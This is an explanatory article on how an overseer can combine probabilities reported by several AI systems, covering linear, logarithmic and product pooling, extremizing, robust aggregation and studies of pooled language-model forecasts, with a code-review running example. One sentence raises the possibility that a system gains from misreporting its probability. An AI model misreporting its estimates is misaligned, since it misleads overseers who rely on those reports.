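# Combining the stated probabilities of several AI systems, in one round or by repeated exchange

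## What does it mean to combine the probabilities of several AI systems?

Probability aggregation is the problem of turning several estimates of how likely something is into one estimate. Statisticians and philosophers have long studied it for estimates made by human experts. It also arises when a person or program asks several AI systems how likely a claim is to be true and has to act on a single number. We call that person or program the overseer, and the number each system reports its stated probability.

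Suppose a company knows from its records that 10% of proposed changes to its software contain a hidden fault. Before one proposed change goes live, two AI systems inspect it, each reading different files. One reports a probability of 0.3 that the change contains a fault, and the other reports 0.4. The overseer must block the change or let it through.

How high the probability of a fault must be to justify blocking a change depends on how bad each mistake would be. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives an everyday example. If getting wet without an umbrella is three times as bad as carrying one on a dry day, the umbrella is worth carrying whenever the chance of rain exceeds 0.25. If releasing a fault is likewise three times as bad as blocking a sound change, either report alone is enough to block. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold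 is 0.5 and neither report reaches it. The two reports together might still reach it, since each system found something suspicious and they looked in different places.

The 10% is the prior, the probability before anyone has read the change. When both systems start from it, it is a common prior. Each system's private information is what it finds in its own files, and its posterior is the probability after it updates on that finding by Bayes' rule. Suppose the first system found an input that the code never checks, and this sign appears in 27% of faulty changes and 7% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 changes, 100 are faulty and 27 of those show the sign; 900 are sound and 63 of those show it. So 27 of the 90 changes with the sign are faulty, which gives a posterior of 0.3.

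The overseer would most like to have the full-information probability, which is the posterior given both systems' private information. It is the best estimate someone could make after reading everything the two systems read. But the overseer receives only the reports, without the findings behind them, and the reports may not be enough to determine this probability. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a doctoral thesis in computer science, shows this with a coin whose probability of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Before any flip, the chance that tomorrow's flip lands heads is 1/2. An observer who has seen one flip land heads should raise that to 2/3. If two observers both report 2/3, the full-information probability is 2/3 if they watched the same flip and 3/4 if they watched different flips, and the overseer cannot tell from the reports which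 is the case.

### Measuring evidence and scoring reports

Log-odds are a more convenient scale for evidence than probabilities. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), and Neyman describes it as the unit for the strength of Bayesian evidence. The prior of 0.1 has log-odds ln(1/9), or −2.20, and the first system's 0.3 has log-odds ln(3/7), or −0.85. The unchecked input therefore raised the log-odds by 1.35, which is ln(27/7), because this sign turns up 27/7 times as often in faulty changes as in sound ones.

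A piece of evidence adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the starting probability, but how much it changes the probability depends on that starting point. A medical test that comes up positive ten times as often in ill people as in healthy ones adds ln 10, or 2.30, when it is positive. That result raises the probability of illness to about 1% for a disease that affects 0.1% of people, and to about 53% for one that affects 10%. The contributions of two pieces of evidence can be added together when the two are independent given the answer, meaning that once the answer is known, the first gives no further hint about the second.

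A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Höltgen explains that when a calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a probability of 0.6, about 60 of them occur. The first system's 0.3 is calibrated if 27 of the 90 changes that receive it turn out to be faulty. If 45 were faulty, 0.3 would be too low, and an overseer with good records could treat every 0.3 from that system as 0.5.

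A calibrated report can still carry almost no information. A system that never opened a file and reported 0.1 for every change would be perfectly calibrated. The general reason, stated in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017), is that a prediction is calibrated exactly when it equals the expected outcome given some body of information, and that body may be very small. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, illustrate this with weather that alternates between rain and no rain. One forecaster says 100% on every rainy day and 0% on every dry one. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps people tell which days will be rainy.

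The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, so lower is better. The forecaster who is always right scores 0, and the one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Foster and Hart write the score as the sum of two parts. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the event happened when that probability was given. The refinement part measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases given the same probability. A forecaster who says 75% before every rainy day and 25% before every dry one scores 1/16, all of it calibration error, and relabelling 75% as 100% and 25% as 0% removes the error entirely. Relabelling doesn't help the forecaster who always says 50%, because wet and dry days get the same number. An overseer can therefore use past records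 to correct a system's numbers, but not to add information that the system never had.

Raw Brier scores also make forecasts of rare events look better than they are. If 10% of software changes are faulty, a system that reports 0.1 for every change without reading any code scores 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, far below the 0.25 it would get by always reporting 0.5. If the first system reports 0.3 for the 90 changes that show its warning sign and 0.08 for the other 910, it scores about 0.086. Only the drop from 0.090 to 0.086 comes from reading the code, and the rest of the improvement on 0.25 comes from faults being rare.

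Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, compared language models with a constant forecast. They took 3,000 settled yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and gave six models only the question text. On the later questions, always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" scored about 0.216, where lower is better. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while a small Qwen model did worse than the constant forecast, at 0.234. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no access to search, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do, but the constant forecast is still a sensible baseline for newer systems.

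### Pooling, exchanging, or both

The simplest way to combine the probabilities is to collect each system's report once and apply a formula. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) defines an aggregation rule as a fixed function that takes several probabilities and returns one. The result depends on the formula. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, plain averaging gives 0.55, while multiplying the odds gives 0.63. Tammet, Järv and Draheim argue in *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) that neither method is correct in general. The right rule depends on what the numbers mean and how their sources are related.

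In some working systems, the overseer sees the agents' reasoning as well as their probabilities. In the *AIA Forecaster* (2025), several agents research a question independently and each produces a probability. The agents never confer, but a supervising agent then looks through their reasoning for disagreements and may search for clarification. The system produces one forecast and applies a statistical correction to it.

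Alternatively, the systems can exchange probabilities. In an announcement protocol, they take turns stating their current probability, and each updates on what the others have announced. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, describe two people, Alice and Bob, who start at 90% and 10% on an election. Alice announces her 90%. Bob considers what private information could have led her there, moves to, say, 30%, and announces that. Alice then revises her own probability. They share only probabilities, so in the software case the system at 0.4 would have to infer what sort of finding lay behind the other's 0.3 without seeing the file. If the announcements settle on one value, the overseer can use it without a pooling formula. Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem gives some reason to expect perfect reasoners with a common prior to reach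 a single value.

Most procedures built for language models have the models exchange information before pooling their probabilities. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a panel of model-based experts gives estimates in rounds. Between rounds, a mediator circulates summary statistics and the main arguments without names, and the last round's estimates are aggregated. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) uses groups of three models that forecast alone, read all three forecasts with their reasons, and revise once. The group's answer is the median. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) lets agents share arguments and documents but keeps their probabilities private, so that no agent can move toward a number without a reason. It then averages the final forecasts and shifts the result toward "no" to correct overconfidence.

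Combining probabilities after models have exchanged their reasoning can count the same evidence twice. Suppose two models start at even odds and each end at 0.7 for the same answer. If their evidence is independent, adding the log-odds gives 0.84. If one model merely adopted the other's argument, there is only one piece of evidence and the answer should stay at 0.7. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) found that the plain sum was overconfident after two models had exchanged their reasoning. Multiplying the sum by a discount between 0 and 1, fitted on separate data, improved calibration. In the example above, a discount of one half would give 0.7.

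### Why two systems report different numbers

Two systems may give different probabilities because they have different evidence. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, a study of human forecasters, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. Without further information, the answer is 0.25. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss should say 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails. That forecaster's answer always differs from 0.25, but it is not a mistake. The two code inspectors, reading different files, may likewise differ without either having made a mistake.

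The systems may also process the same evidence differently. If a file contains an unchecked input, one system may treat it as serious and another as routine. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gave language models identical market data and news and still found large gaps between their probabilities, including between two Llama 4 models from the same family. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) found that where seven models' scores of the same corporate calls diverged, analysts and investors did not go on to disagree more. It therefore offers no evidence, in finance, that gaps between models identify questions that are hard for everybody.

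*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.943 between the probabilities that seven models gave for 104 football matches. Averaging those probabilities gave a Brier score only 0.0047 better than a typical model's. The high correlation does not necessarily contradict the gaps between models on market questions, because two models' probabilities can rise and fall together while one model's stay well above the other's.

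Finally, one system may give different answers to the same input on different runs. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) had a model make the same forecast three times in each of 6,075 cases, and about 96% of the total variance was between cases rather than between repeated runs. This suggests that the forecasts were fairly stable, though the share depends partly on how varied the cases were, and a small difference between runs can still matter near a threshold. Making a model always choose its most probable next word does not remove all the variation. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran four models in that mode on reworded mathematics problems, and between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed, because the software that runs the models does not behave identically each time.

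Forecasting researchers use "noise" to mean more than run-to-run variation. Satopää and colleagues define it as any variation unrelated to the outcome, and distinguish it from bias, a steady lean in one direction. A forecaster adds noise, for example, by mistaking an irrelevant coin toss for one of the two that determine the outcome. A code inspector that always flags a harmless comment as suspicious is also noisy in this sense, and running it ten times will not remove the noise. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, applied the same division to language models, sampling five forecasts per question. They found that models with similar overall accuracy could differ in their mix of bias, information and noise.

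An overseer can partly separate these causes by experiment. Running one system twice on the same file exposes random variation, and giving both systems the same file exposes differences in processing. How to combine the reports depends on the cause. Averaging repeated runs reduces random variation. When the systems have different evidence, the reports should be combined in a way closer to addition. When two systems read the same evidence differently, the overseer cannot tell from the probabilities alone which reading is better and needs a track record. The classical theorems about exchanging probabilities assume the most favourable case, in which everyone reasons perfectly from a common prior and their probabilities can differ only because of private information.

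Kong and Schoenebeck ask whether the participants in that case come to agree within a reasonable time, and whether their agreement reflects everything they collectively knew. An overseer of real systems also has to ask which formula suits reports that arrive only once, how well such formulas work on language models, and how much of the theory holds without a shared prior or perfect reasoning. Another question is whether the number a language model prints is a posterior at all, and how that number changes when the model reads another model's number. A system might also gain from misreporting, in which case even a perfectly reasoned exchange could mislead. After any of these procedures, the overseer still has to decide how much to infer from the systems' agreement or disagreement.

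## How can an overseer combine reports that are given once?

An overseer who hears from each system only once needs a formula that turns several probabilities into one. The most common is the linear pool, a weighted average:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights add up to 1, and an overseer who trusts one system more can give it a larger weight. The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds instead, then converts the result back into a probability:

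ln(p/(1−p)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1−p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1−pₙ))

With equal weights, the code inspectors' reports of 0.3 and 0.4 give 0.350 in the linear pool and 0.348 in the logarithmic pool. The gap widens when one report is close to 0 or 1. For reports of 0.01 and 0.5, the linear pool gives 0.255 and the logarithmic pool 0.09, because it takes strong evidence to get from 0.5 down to 0.01, and that move is large on the log-odds scale. In Neyman's toy example, a monster hides under one of three beds, and two experts each look under a different bed and see nothing. Each expert gives the bed they checked a probability of 0.04% and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The linear pool gives the third bed just under 50%, while the logarithmic pool gives it about 95%.

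For a yes-or-no question, both pools always land between the lowest and the highest report. But the code inspectors' separate findings may together justify more worry than either inspector reported. The Bayesian product rule can give a probability outside that range. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017) explain in *Robust Forecast Aggregation* that the rule gives the full-information probability whenever the systems' evidence is independent given the answer. In log-odds, the overseer adds up the n reports and subtracts the prior n−1 times, because each report includes the prior and the total should include it only once.

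For the proposed software change, the reports have log-odds of −0.85 and −0.41, and the prior has −2.20. Adding the reports and subtracting the prior gives −0.85 − 0.41 + 2.20 = 0.94, which is a probability of 0.72. Counting cases gives the same answer. The first system's warning sign appears in 27% of faulty changes and 7% of sound ones. Suppose the second system's sign appears in 9% of all changes. Its report of 0.4 then implies that the sign appears in 36% of faulty changes and 6% of sound ones. Out of 100,000 changes, 10,000 are faulty, and 972 of those show both signs. Of the 90,000 sound changes, 378 show both. So 972 of the 1,350 changes with both signs are faulty, or 72%.

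An overseer who forgot to subtract the prior would get 0.22, which is lower than either report, even though both systems had found evidence of a fault. When the prior is high, the same mistake makes the result too high. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives an example with a prior of 0.8 and two reports of 8/9. The right answer is 0.941, but the sum without the prior subtracted gives 0.985.

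The figure of 0.72 depends on the independence assumption. If the second system had read everything the first one read, plus some files of its own, its 0.4 would already include the first system's finding, and the right answer would be 0.4. An overseer who blocks changes above 0.5 would block this one at 0.72 and release it at 0.4, even though the reports are the same in both cases. To combine the reports correctly, the overseer must also know the prior and how the two bodies of evidence are related.

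Reports based on physically independent evidence may still not be independent given the answer. Suppose two observers of the earlier coin of unknown bias each saw a different flip land heads, and each reports a probability of 2/3 for heads tomorrow. The product rule gives 0.8, but the right answer is 0.75. The flips are physically independent, but both are evidence about the coin's bias. Learning tomorrow's result would leave most of the uncertainty about the bias in place, so one flip would still be evidence about the other.

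### Why averages are too timid

The table below shows how the two inspectors handle 100,000 changes, assuming independence. The first inspector reports 0.08 when it finds no warning sign, and the second reports 0.07.

| First report | Second report | Number of changes | Average of the reports | Share actually faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 1,350 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| 0.08 | 0.40 | 7,650 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
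| 0.30 | 0.07 | 7,650 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 0.08 | 0.07 | 83,350 | 0.075 | 0.056 |

Each system is perfectly calibrated, but their average is uncalibrated because it is too close to the base rate of 0.10 in every row. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if more than one of them gets weight. They also proved that the average lacks sharpness, meaning that it stays too near the base rate.

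Let Y be 1 for a faulty change and 0 for a sound one, and let p̄ be the linear pool. If report pᵢ is calibrated, then pᵢY and pᵢ² have the same average over many cases. Taking the weighted sum over the systems shows that p̄Y has the same average as the weighted sum of the pᵢ². Subtracting the average of p̄² from both sides turns the left side into the average of p̄(Y − p̄), which would be zero if the pool were calibrated. The right side becomes the average spread of the reports around p̄, which is positive unless the systems always agree. So faults are more common than the pooled probability implies when it is high, and rarer when it is low.

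How underconfident the pool is therefore depends on how much its members disagree. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) defines a measure of underconfidence that equals twice the expected disagreement. Disagreement also has a benefit. For members of a given accuracy, the pool scores better the more they disagree, so it can forecast well and still be underconfident.

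The usual remedy is extremizing, which pushes the pooled probability outward. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1−p)ᵃ)

which multiplies the log-odds by a. With a = 2.5, a pooled 0.7 becomes 0.89.

One of their two reasons for extremizing is that random error makes an average too moderate. If the best available probability is 0.99, forecasters who scatter around it at random can miss by at most 0.01 upward but by much more downward, so their average falls below 0.99. The median does not have this problem. The other reason is that sensible forecasters give less extreme probabilities when they know they lack evidence, but the group as a whole may have the evidence that each member lacks.

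Baron and colleagues fitted the exponent to forecasts of international events by about 2,000 people. For the average forecast, the best value was 2.43 among those who rated themselves more expert on a question and 3.08 among the rest. For the median, the best values were 1.78 and 2.34. If random scatter were the only problem, the median would have needed no correction, so the second reason, missing information, seems to matter too. The smaller correction for the more expert forecasters is consistent with this, since they were presumably missing less.

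Extremizing can easily move an estimate in the wrong direction. The formula above pushes probabilities away from 0.5. For the software change, both systems had raised their estimates from the prior of 0.1, but with a = 2.5 the formula lowers their average from 0.35 to 0.18. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, therefore measure extremity from the prior. In a city where it rains on 10% of days, they count a forecast of 40% as more extreme than one of 30%. Neyman points out that multiplying the equally weighted logarithmic pool's distance from the prior by the number of systems, all in log-odds, gives exactly the product rule. Most experts share some evidence, so the right multiple is usually smaller.

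Lichtendahl and colleagues also show that shared information can make it right to pull the average back toward the prior, which they call anti-extremizing. This can happen even when all the evidence is private. Suppose one inspector reports 0.4 and the other, having found strong signs that the change is sound, reports 0.01. The average is 0.205, about twice the prior, but the product rule gives 0.057, which is below the prior. Extremizing would move the average even further from 0.057.

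Some forecasters are also overconfident to begin with. Baron and colleagues found cases in which the best exponent was below 1, and they presume that the individual judgments were already much too extreme. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that the exponent is one more free parameter, and that a value that worked on one set of questions may not suit the next.

### What the axioms favour

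Another way to choose a pool is to list the properties that any reasonable rule should have and see which rules have them, an approach Genest and Zidek surveyed in 1986. When there are at least three possible outcomes, a rule with two such properties must be a linear pool, which is a weighted average of the individuals' probabilities. The first property is independence (in a different sense from the independence of evidence), which means that the pooled probability of an event should depend only on the probabilities the individuals gave to that event. The second is a form of unanimity, which means that if everyone gives an event the same probability, the pooled probability should be the same too.

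Neither unanimity nor independence suits an overseer who is collecting evidence. If two inspectors with independent findings each report 0.4 against a prior of 0.1, the right answer is 0.8, but unanimity would require 0.4. In the monster example, the independence condition prevents the linear pool from reflecting that two of the three beds are nearly ruled out.

The logarithmic pool is the natural choice for an overseer who wants the same result whether the systems' reports are pooled before or after updating on new evidence. This property is called external Bayesianity. Suppose two systems report probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5 that a change is faulty, and then a test result arrives that is nine times as likely if the change is faulty as if it is not. The linear pool gives 0.75 if the overseer pools the reports and then updates, but 0.49 if each system updates before the reports are pooled.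 The logarithmic pool gives 0.47 in both cases.

The product rule suits systems that have different evidence. When only one of two systems learns something new, the product rule moves the combined log-odds by the full strength of that finding, while an equally weighted logarithmic pool moves them by half as much. But if both systems learn the same thing, the product rule counts it twice.

Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that linear pooling may be justified on procedural grounds but not on epistemic ones, that is, not as a way of getting at the truth. An equal average might suit a committee whose members are each entitled to an equal say, for instance. Logarithmic pooling (which they call geometric) and multiplicative pooling can both be justified epistemically. The choice between them depends on what information lies behind the opinions, so an overseer can't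 choose from the axioms alone and has to know something about the evidence. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, found conditions under which logarithmic pooling gives the same result as full Bayesian updating from a common prior, but they describe those conditions as restrictive.

### Guarantees when the dependence is unknown

Robust forecast aggregation is used when the overseer doesn't know which of several possible situations holds. The aim is to find the rule that does least badly in the worst case. Arieli and colleagues measure a rule by its regret, the expected squared gap between the rule's output and the full-information probability in the worst situation the overseer considers possible. This equals the amount by which the rule's expected Brier score exceeds that of someone who has all the evidence.

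If the systems' information may be dependent in any way, no rule for combining their reports can guarantee a lower regret than ignoring them and always answering 0.5, which guarantees a regret of at most 0.25. Suppose each of two files independently uses one of two date formats with equal probability, and the change is faulty exactly when the formats differ. Each system reads one file and can only report 0.5. An overseer who sees two reports of 0.5 can do no better than answer 0.5, which incurs a loss of 0.25 every time, while someone who read both files would know the answer and incur no loss.

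The overseer can do much better if one of the two systems is known to have all the information the other has, even if the overseer can't tell which. Plain averaging then has a regret of 0.0625. Its worst case is when a system with no information reports 0.5 and the other reports the correct answer with certainty, which leaves the average 0.25 away from the truth. Arieli and colleagues instead weight each report p by its precision, 1/(p(1−p)), so that reports near 0 or 1 count for more. If the reports are more than 0.4 apart, they use the square roots of these weights. This lowers the regret to about 0.0225, which they prove is the lowest any rule can achieve.

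When the evidence is independent given the answer, the overseer lacks only the prior. Arieli and colleagues suggest using the average of the two reports as a stand-in for the prior and then applying the product rule. This method has a regret of 0.0260, and no rule can get below 0.0225. Later work has come close to that limit. Guo, Hartline and colleagues reached 0.0226 in 2025 with an algorithm, and Chen and colleagues got just under that with an explicit formula. For reports no more than 0.4 apart, algebra shows that precision weighting and the stand-in prior give the same formula. For reports of 0.3 and 0.4, that formula gives 0.347.

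These numbers are small, but they are less reassuring when the event is rare. Over the whole table of 100,000 changes, the stand-in rule has an expected loss of about 0.006, because the pair of reports for which it returns 0.347 instead of the correct 0.72 is uncommon. A rule that ignored both systems and always returned 0.1 would lose about 0.013, which is also within the 0.0260 guarantee. An overseer who knows the base rate should instead use it in the product rule, which has no regret under independence.

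Adding more systems does not make up for not knowing the prior. Arieli and colleagues prove that with n systems whose signals are independent given the answer and identically distributed, the best possible regret climbs back toward 0.25 as n grows. They illustrate why with two worlds. In one, the prior is 0.5, the event will happen, and three quarters of the systems say 0.75 while the rest say 0.25. In the other, the prior is 0.7, the event will not happen, and the systems split the same way. An overseer could not tell these worlds apart, however many systems it surveyed. The regret is so large because someone who knew the prior would be almost certain of the answer.

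Chen and colleagues also drop the earlier work's assumption that the evidence bears directly on the outcome. In their model, it bears on an underlying condition that makes the outcome more or less likely, as the flips did with the biased coin. For example, the files might show whether a piece of software is well or badly maintained, but even badly maintained software is often free of faults. The overseer doesn't know how likely each condition is or how likely a fault is under it. Their rule adds the two log-odds and multiplies the sum by 0.585, which makes it a mildly extremized version of the ordinary logarithmic pool, where the multiplier is 0.5. Its regret is 0.0255, compared with 0.0298 for the best older rule they tested and a lower bound of 0.0234 for any rule. But because the rule has no prior, it pushes the combined probability away from 0.5 instead, and it gives 0.32 for the software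 change.

An overseer who keeps a log of past reports can do better even without learning the outcomes. A calibrated system's reports average out to the base rate, so the overseer can work out the prior from the log. Chen and colleagues note that knowing the prior reduces the regret to zero when the evidence bears directly on the outcome and is independent given that outcome. The regret also falls to zero when one system has all the information the other has, because the overseer can tell from the spread of past reports which system is better informed. The log does not help under arbitrary dependence, where the regret stays at 0.25.

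### Using calibration, or asking more questions

*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) assumes only that every forecaster is calibrated and that the overseer knows how often each combination of reports occurs. Sometimes this is enough to determine the right probability. In the paper's example, one forecaster gives a 1/3 chance of rain on each day in the first two thirds of a season and 2/3 in the last third. The other gives 2/3 in the first third and 1/3 after that. Since the second forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 2/3 of the days in the first third. Since the first is calibrated, it rains on 1/3 of the days in the first two thirds combined. The rain in the first third accounts for all of those days, so it never rains in the middle third, and the right probability there is 0 even though both forecasters say 1/3.

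The same reasoning does not narrow the combined probability for the two code inspectors. The first system gives 9,000 changes a probability of 0.3, and 2,700 of them are faulty. The second gives 9,000 changes a probability of 0.4, and 3,600 of them are faulty. Both groups include the same 1,350 changes. Both systems would still be calibrated if all of those 1,350 were faulty, or if none were. Without an assumption about dependence, the probability that a change is faulty when the first system gives it 0.3 and the second gives it 0.4 could be anything from 0 to 1.

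Guo and colleagues use a linear program to choose the decision with the highest payoff in the worst case that calibration permits. If calibration is exact, the guaranteed payoff is at least as high as that from following any single forecaster, though it can be lower than what someone who knew the full dependence would get. The overseer can learn the rule from the stream of reports without seeing any outcomes, with an average shortfall that shrinks toward zero. This requires the combinations of reports to come from a fixed distribution, so it would fail if the mix of software changes kept shifting.

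Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, want the combined forecast to be calibrated as well, so that anyone can use it for any decision. They assume the overseer knows how common each type of case is and what each expert reports for each type, but not how likely the event is in any of them. Suppose there are three equally common types. One expert says 0.3 for the first two and 0.7 for the third. Another says 0.1 for the first and 0.6 for the other two. Because both experts are calibrated, the first type's probability is 0.1 and the first two average 0.3, so the second's must be 0.5. The combined expert can report 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7, which is more informative than either original. Tang and Zhang prove that an efficient algorithm can find such an improvement whenever one exists, as long as the combined expert may randomize its reports. If it must always give the same report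 for the same type of case, the problem is NP-hard even with two experts, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

When the two coin observers both report 2/3, the overseer can also ask the first what number it expects from the second. If they watched the same flip, it will say 2/3. If they watched different flips, it will say 5/9, because the second observer might have seen tails. From this answer, the overseer can tell whether the combined probability should be 2/3 or 3/4.

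*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for a quantity that is the sum of independent pieces of evidence. Each piece may be known to one expert, several or all. The paper measures a rule's error as the share of the possible improvement over the prior that the rule misses in the worst case. With n experts and d well-chosen questions, the lowest achievable error is 1 − d/n, so n questions can reduce it to zero. Some of those questions are hard to answer because an expert may have to reason about what many others believe. If the number of experts each question may involve is limited, the error stays close to 1 until that limit reaches roughly the square root of n.

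The model also assumes that every expert knows how everyone's evidence is related. A code inspector that doesn't know which files the other inspector read could not predict the probability it would report.

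## How well does pooling work with language models?

Teams of AI forecasters are now nearly as accurate as teams of human professionals, but a carelessly built pool of language models can do worse than always forecasting 0.5. A pool's accuracy depends mostly on how good the individual forecasts are and how much their errors overlap.

### A pool that lost to a constant forecast

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 language models for the probability of statements based on 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Ten were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and five were small models that can run on a local computer. Douven instructed each model to think briefly and answer without searching the internet.

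Questions that resolved before a model's training cutoff are a poor test, because the answers may be in its training data. The latest cutoff among the 15 models was August 2025, so Douven compared the pooling methods on the 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025. Of these, 44 resolved "yes" and 50 resolved "no".

| Method | Brier score on the 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Median of the reports | 0.343 |
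| Average of the reports | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Always saying 0.5 | 0.250 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

An overseer would have done better to ignore the reports than to average them or rely on any single model, since all 15 models scored worse than the neural network. The average was on the correct side of 0.5 for 51% of the questions, about what guessing would achieve. The reports must also have been too far from 0.5, because the score was above 0.25, which a forecaster who knows nothing can get by always saying 0.5. For example, a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 0.2 and 0.8 scores 0.34 on average.

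The logarithmic pool did even worse than the median. It gives extra influence to reports near 0 or 1, which helps only if strong evidence supports them. The four Claude models that Li and colleagues tested without search did beat a constant forecast on Polymarket questions, so Douven's result may partly reflect the choice of questions.

### Learning the weights from past questions

Logistic regression multiplies each report by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total into a probability. Douven fitted the weights to 160 questions that had resolved before September 2025. The neural network learned from the same questions and could fit more complicated patterns, but its Brier score was worse. Logistic regression's score was only 0.009 better than the constant forecast's, which is weak evidence of a real difference on 94 questions.

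Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a high report from any of those nine models lowered the pooled probability. A negative weight can make sense even if the model isn't systematically wrong. Suppose two models overrate the chance of dramatic events, but only the first has any information about the case. A high report from the first could come from the shared tendency or from that information. If the second model's report is also high, the shared tendency becomes the more likely explanation, and the overseer should lower the estimate.

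Douven also looked for a short formula that would imitate a neural network trained on the reports. The simplest useful one subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and treats the difference as log-odds. If Gemini Pro reports 0.7 and Claude Haiku reports 0.4, the difference is 0.3, which gives a probability of 0.57. The formula scored 0.243 on the 94 questions, though the data used to find it included about half of them. It also can't produce a probability below 0.27 or above 0.73, so some of its success comes from staying near 0.5.

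Given one true statement and one false one, the logistic regression would rate the true one higher about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the plain average. Douven concludes that the learned weights make use of differences between the models' errors and do not simply favour the best models. The size of a model's weight was almost uncorrelated with its accuracy but had a correlation of 0.48 with how independent its errors were. With only 15 models, though, the 0.48 correlation falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

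The weights also came from questions whose answers may have been in some models' training data (contamination). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the correct side of 0.5 for 70% of the questions that resolved before its training cutoff, but 44% of those that resolved later. On Douven's initial set of 208 questions, the small models' average had a Brier score 36% worse than the commercial models' average. On the 94 uncontaminated questions, the gap was 9%. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from second place to ninth, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. An overseer who sets weights from old questions may therefore give the most weight to models whose training data included the answers.

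Manifold's traders did much better than the models. On the initial 208 questions, market prices as of August 2025 scored 0.132, while the models' average scored 0.266. Unlike the models, traders could look things up and react to one another's bets.

An earlier study was more encouraging. Douven recounts that Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) took the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 tournament questions and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy from a crowd of 925 people. Douven points out that the crowd consisted of volunteers forecasting at a single point in time, which is easier to match than an active market. With only 31 questions, even a sizeable difference could also fail to reach statistical significance.

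### Forecasting teams in 2026

The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI forecasting bots, some with search tools, compete against each other and against professional forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of ten professionals, on a scale where 0 means equal accuracy. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The bot team had been 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points behind in a spring 2026 tournament with 173 bots and 297 scored questions.

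Adding more bots made the team worse. A team of all 274 summer bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, and Wilson found that every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the top ten bots. An overseer who wants to pool only the best systems has to identify them before the outcomes are known, which requires a track record. Four of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot.

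Bots that search differently may still be about equally accurate. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eleven bots on the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search set-ups, and noise could explain the small differences in their scores.

Results on another benchmark support the same conclusion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), the best AI systems are probably now about as accurate as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

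Averaging can also help with quantities other than probabilities. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight estimation problems, such as rough calculations of large unknown quantities. Averaging repeated answers from one model reduced the error, as did averaging across models. The average percentage error fell by up to 37 percentage points. Such estimates can be several times too high or too low, so there is more scatter for averaging to remove than with probabilities.

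### How many independent forecasters is a pool worth?

Averaging removes errors that differ between forecasters and keeps the errors they share. Let σ² be the variance of each forecaster's error, and let ρ be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. The sum of n errors has variance nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ², where the first term comes from the individual errors and the second from the overlap between pairs. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n²:

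variance of the average = σ²(1 + (n−1)ρ) / n

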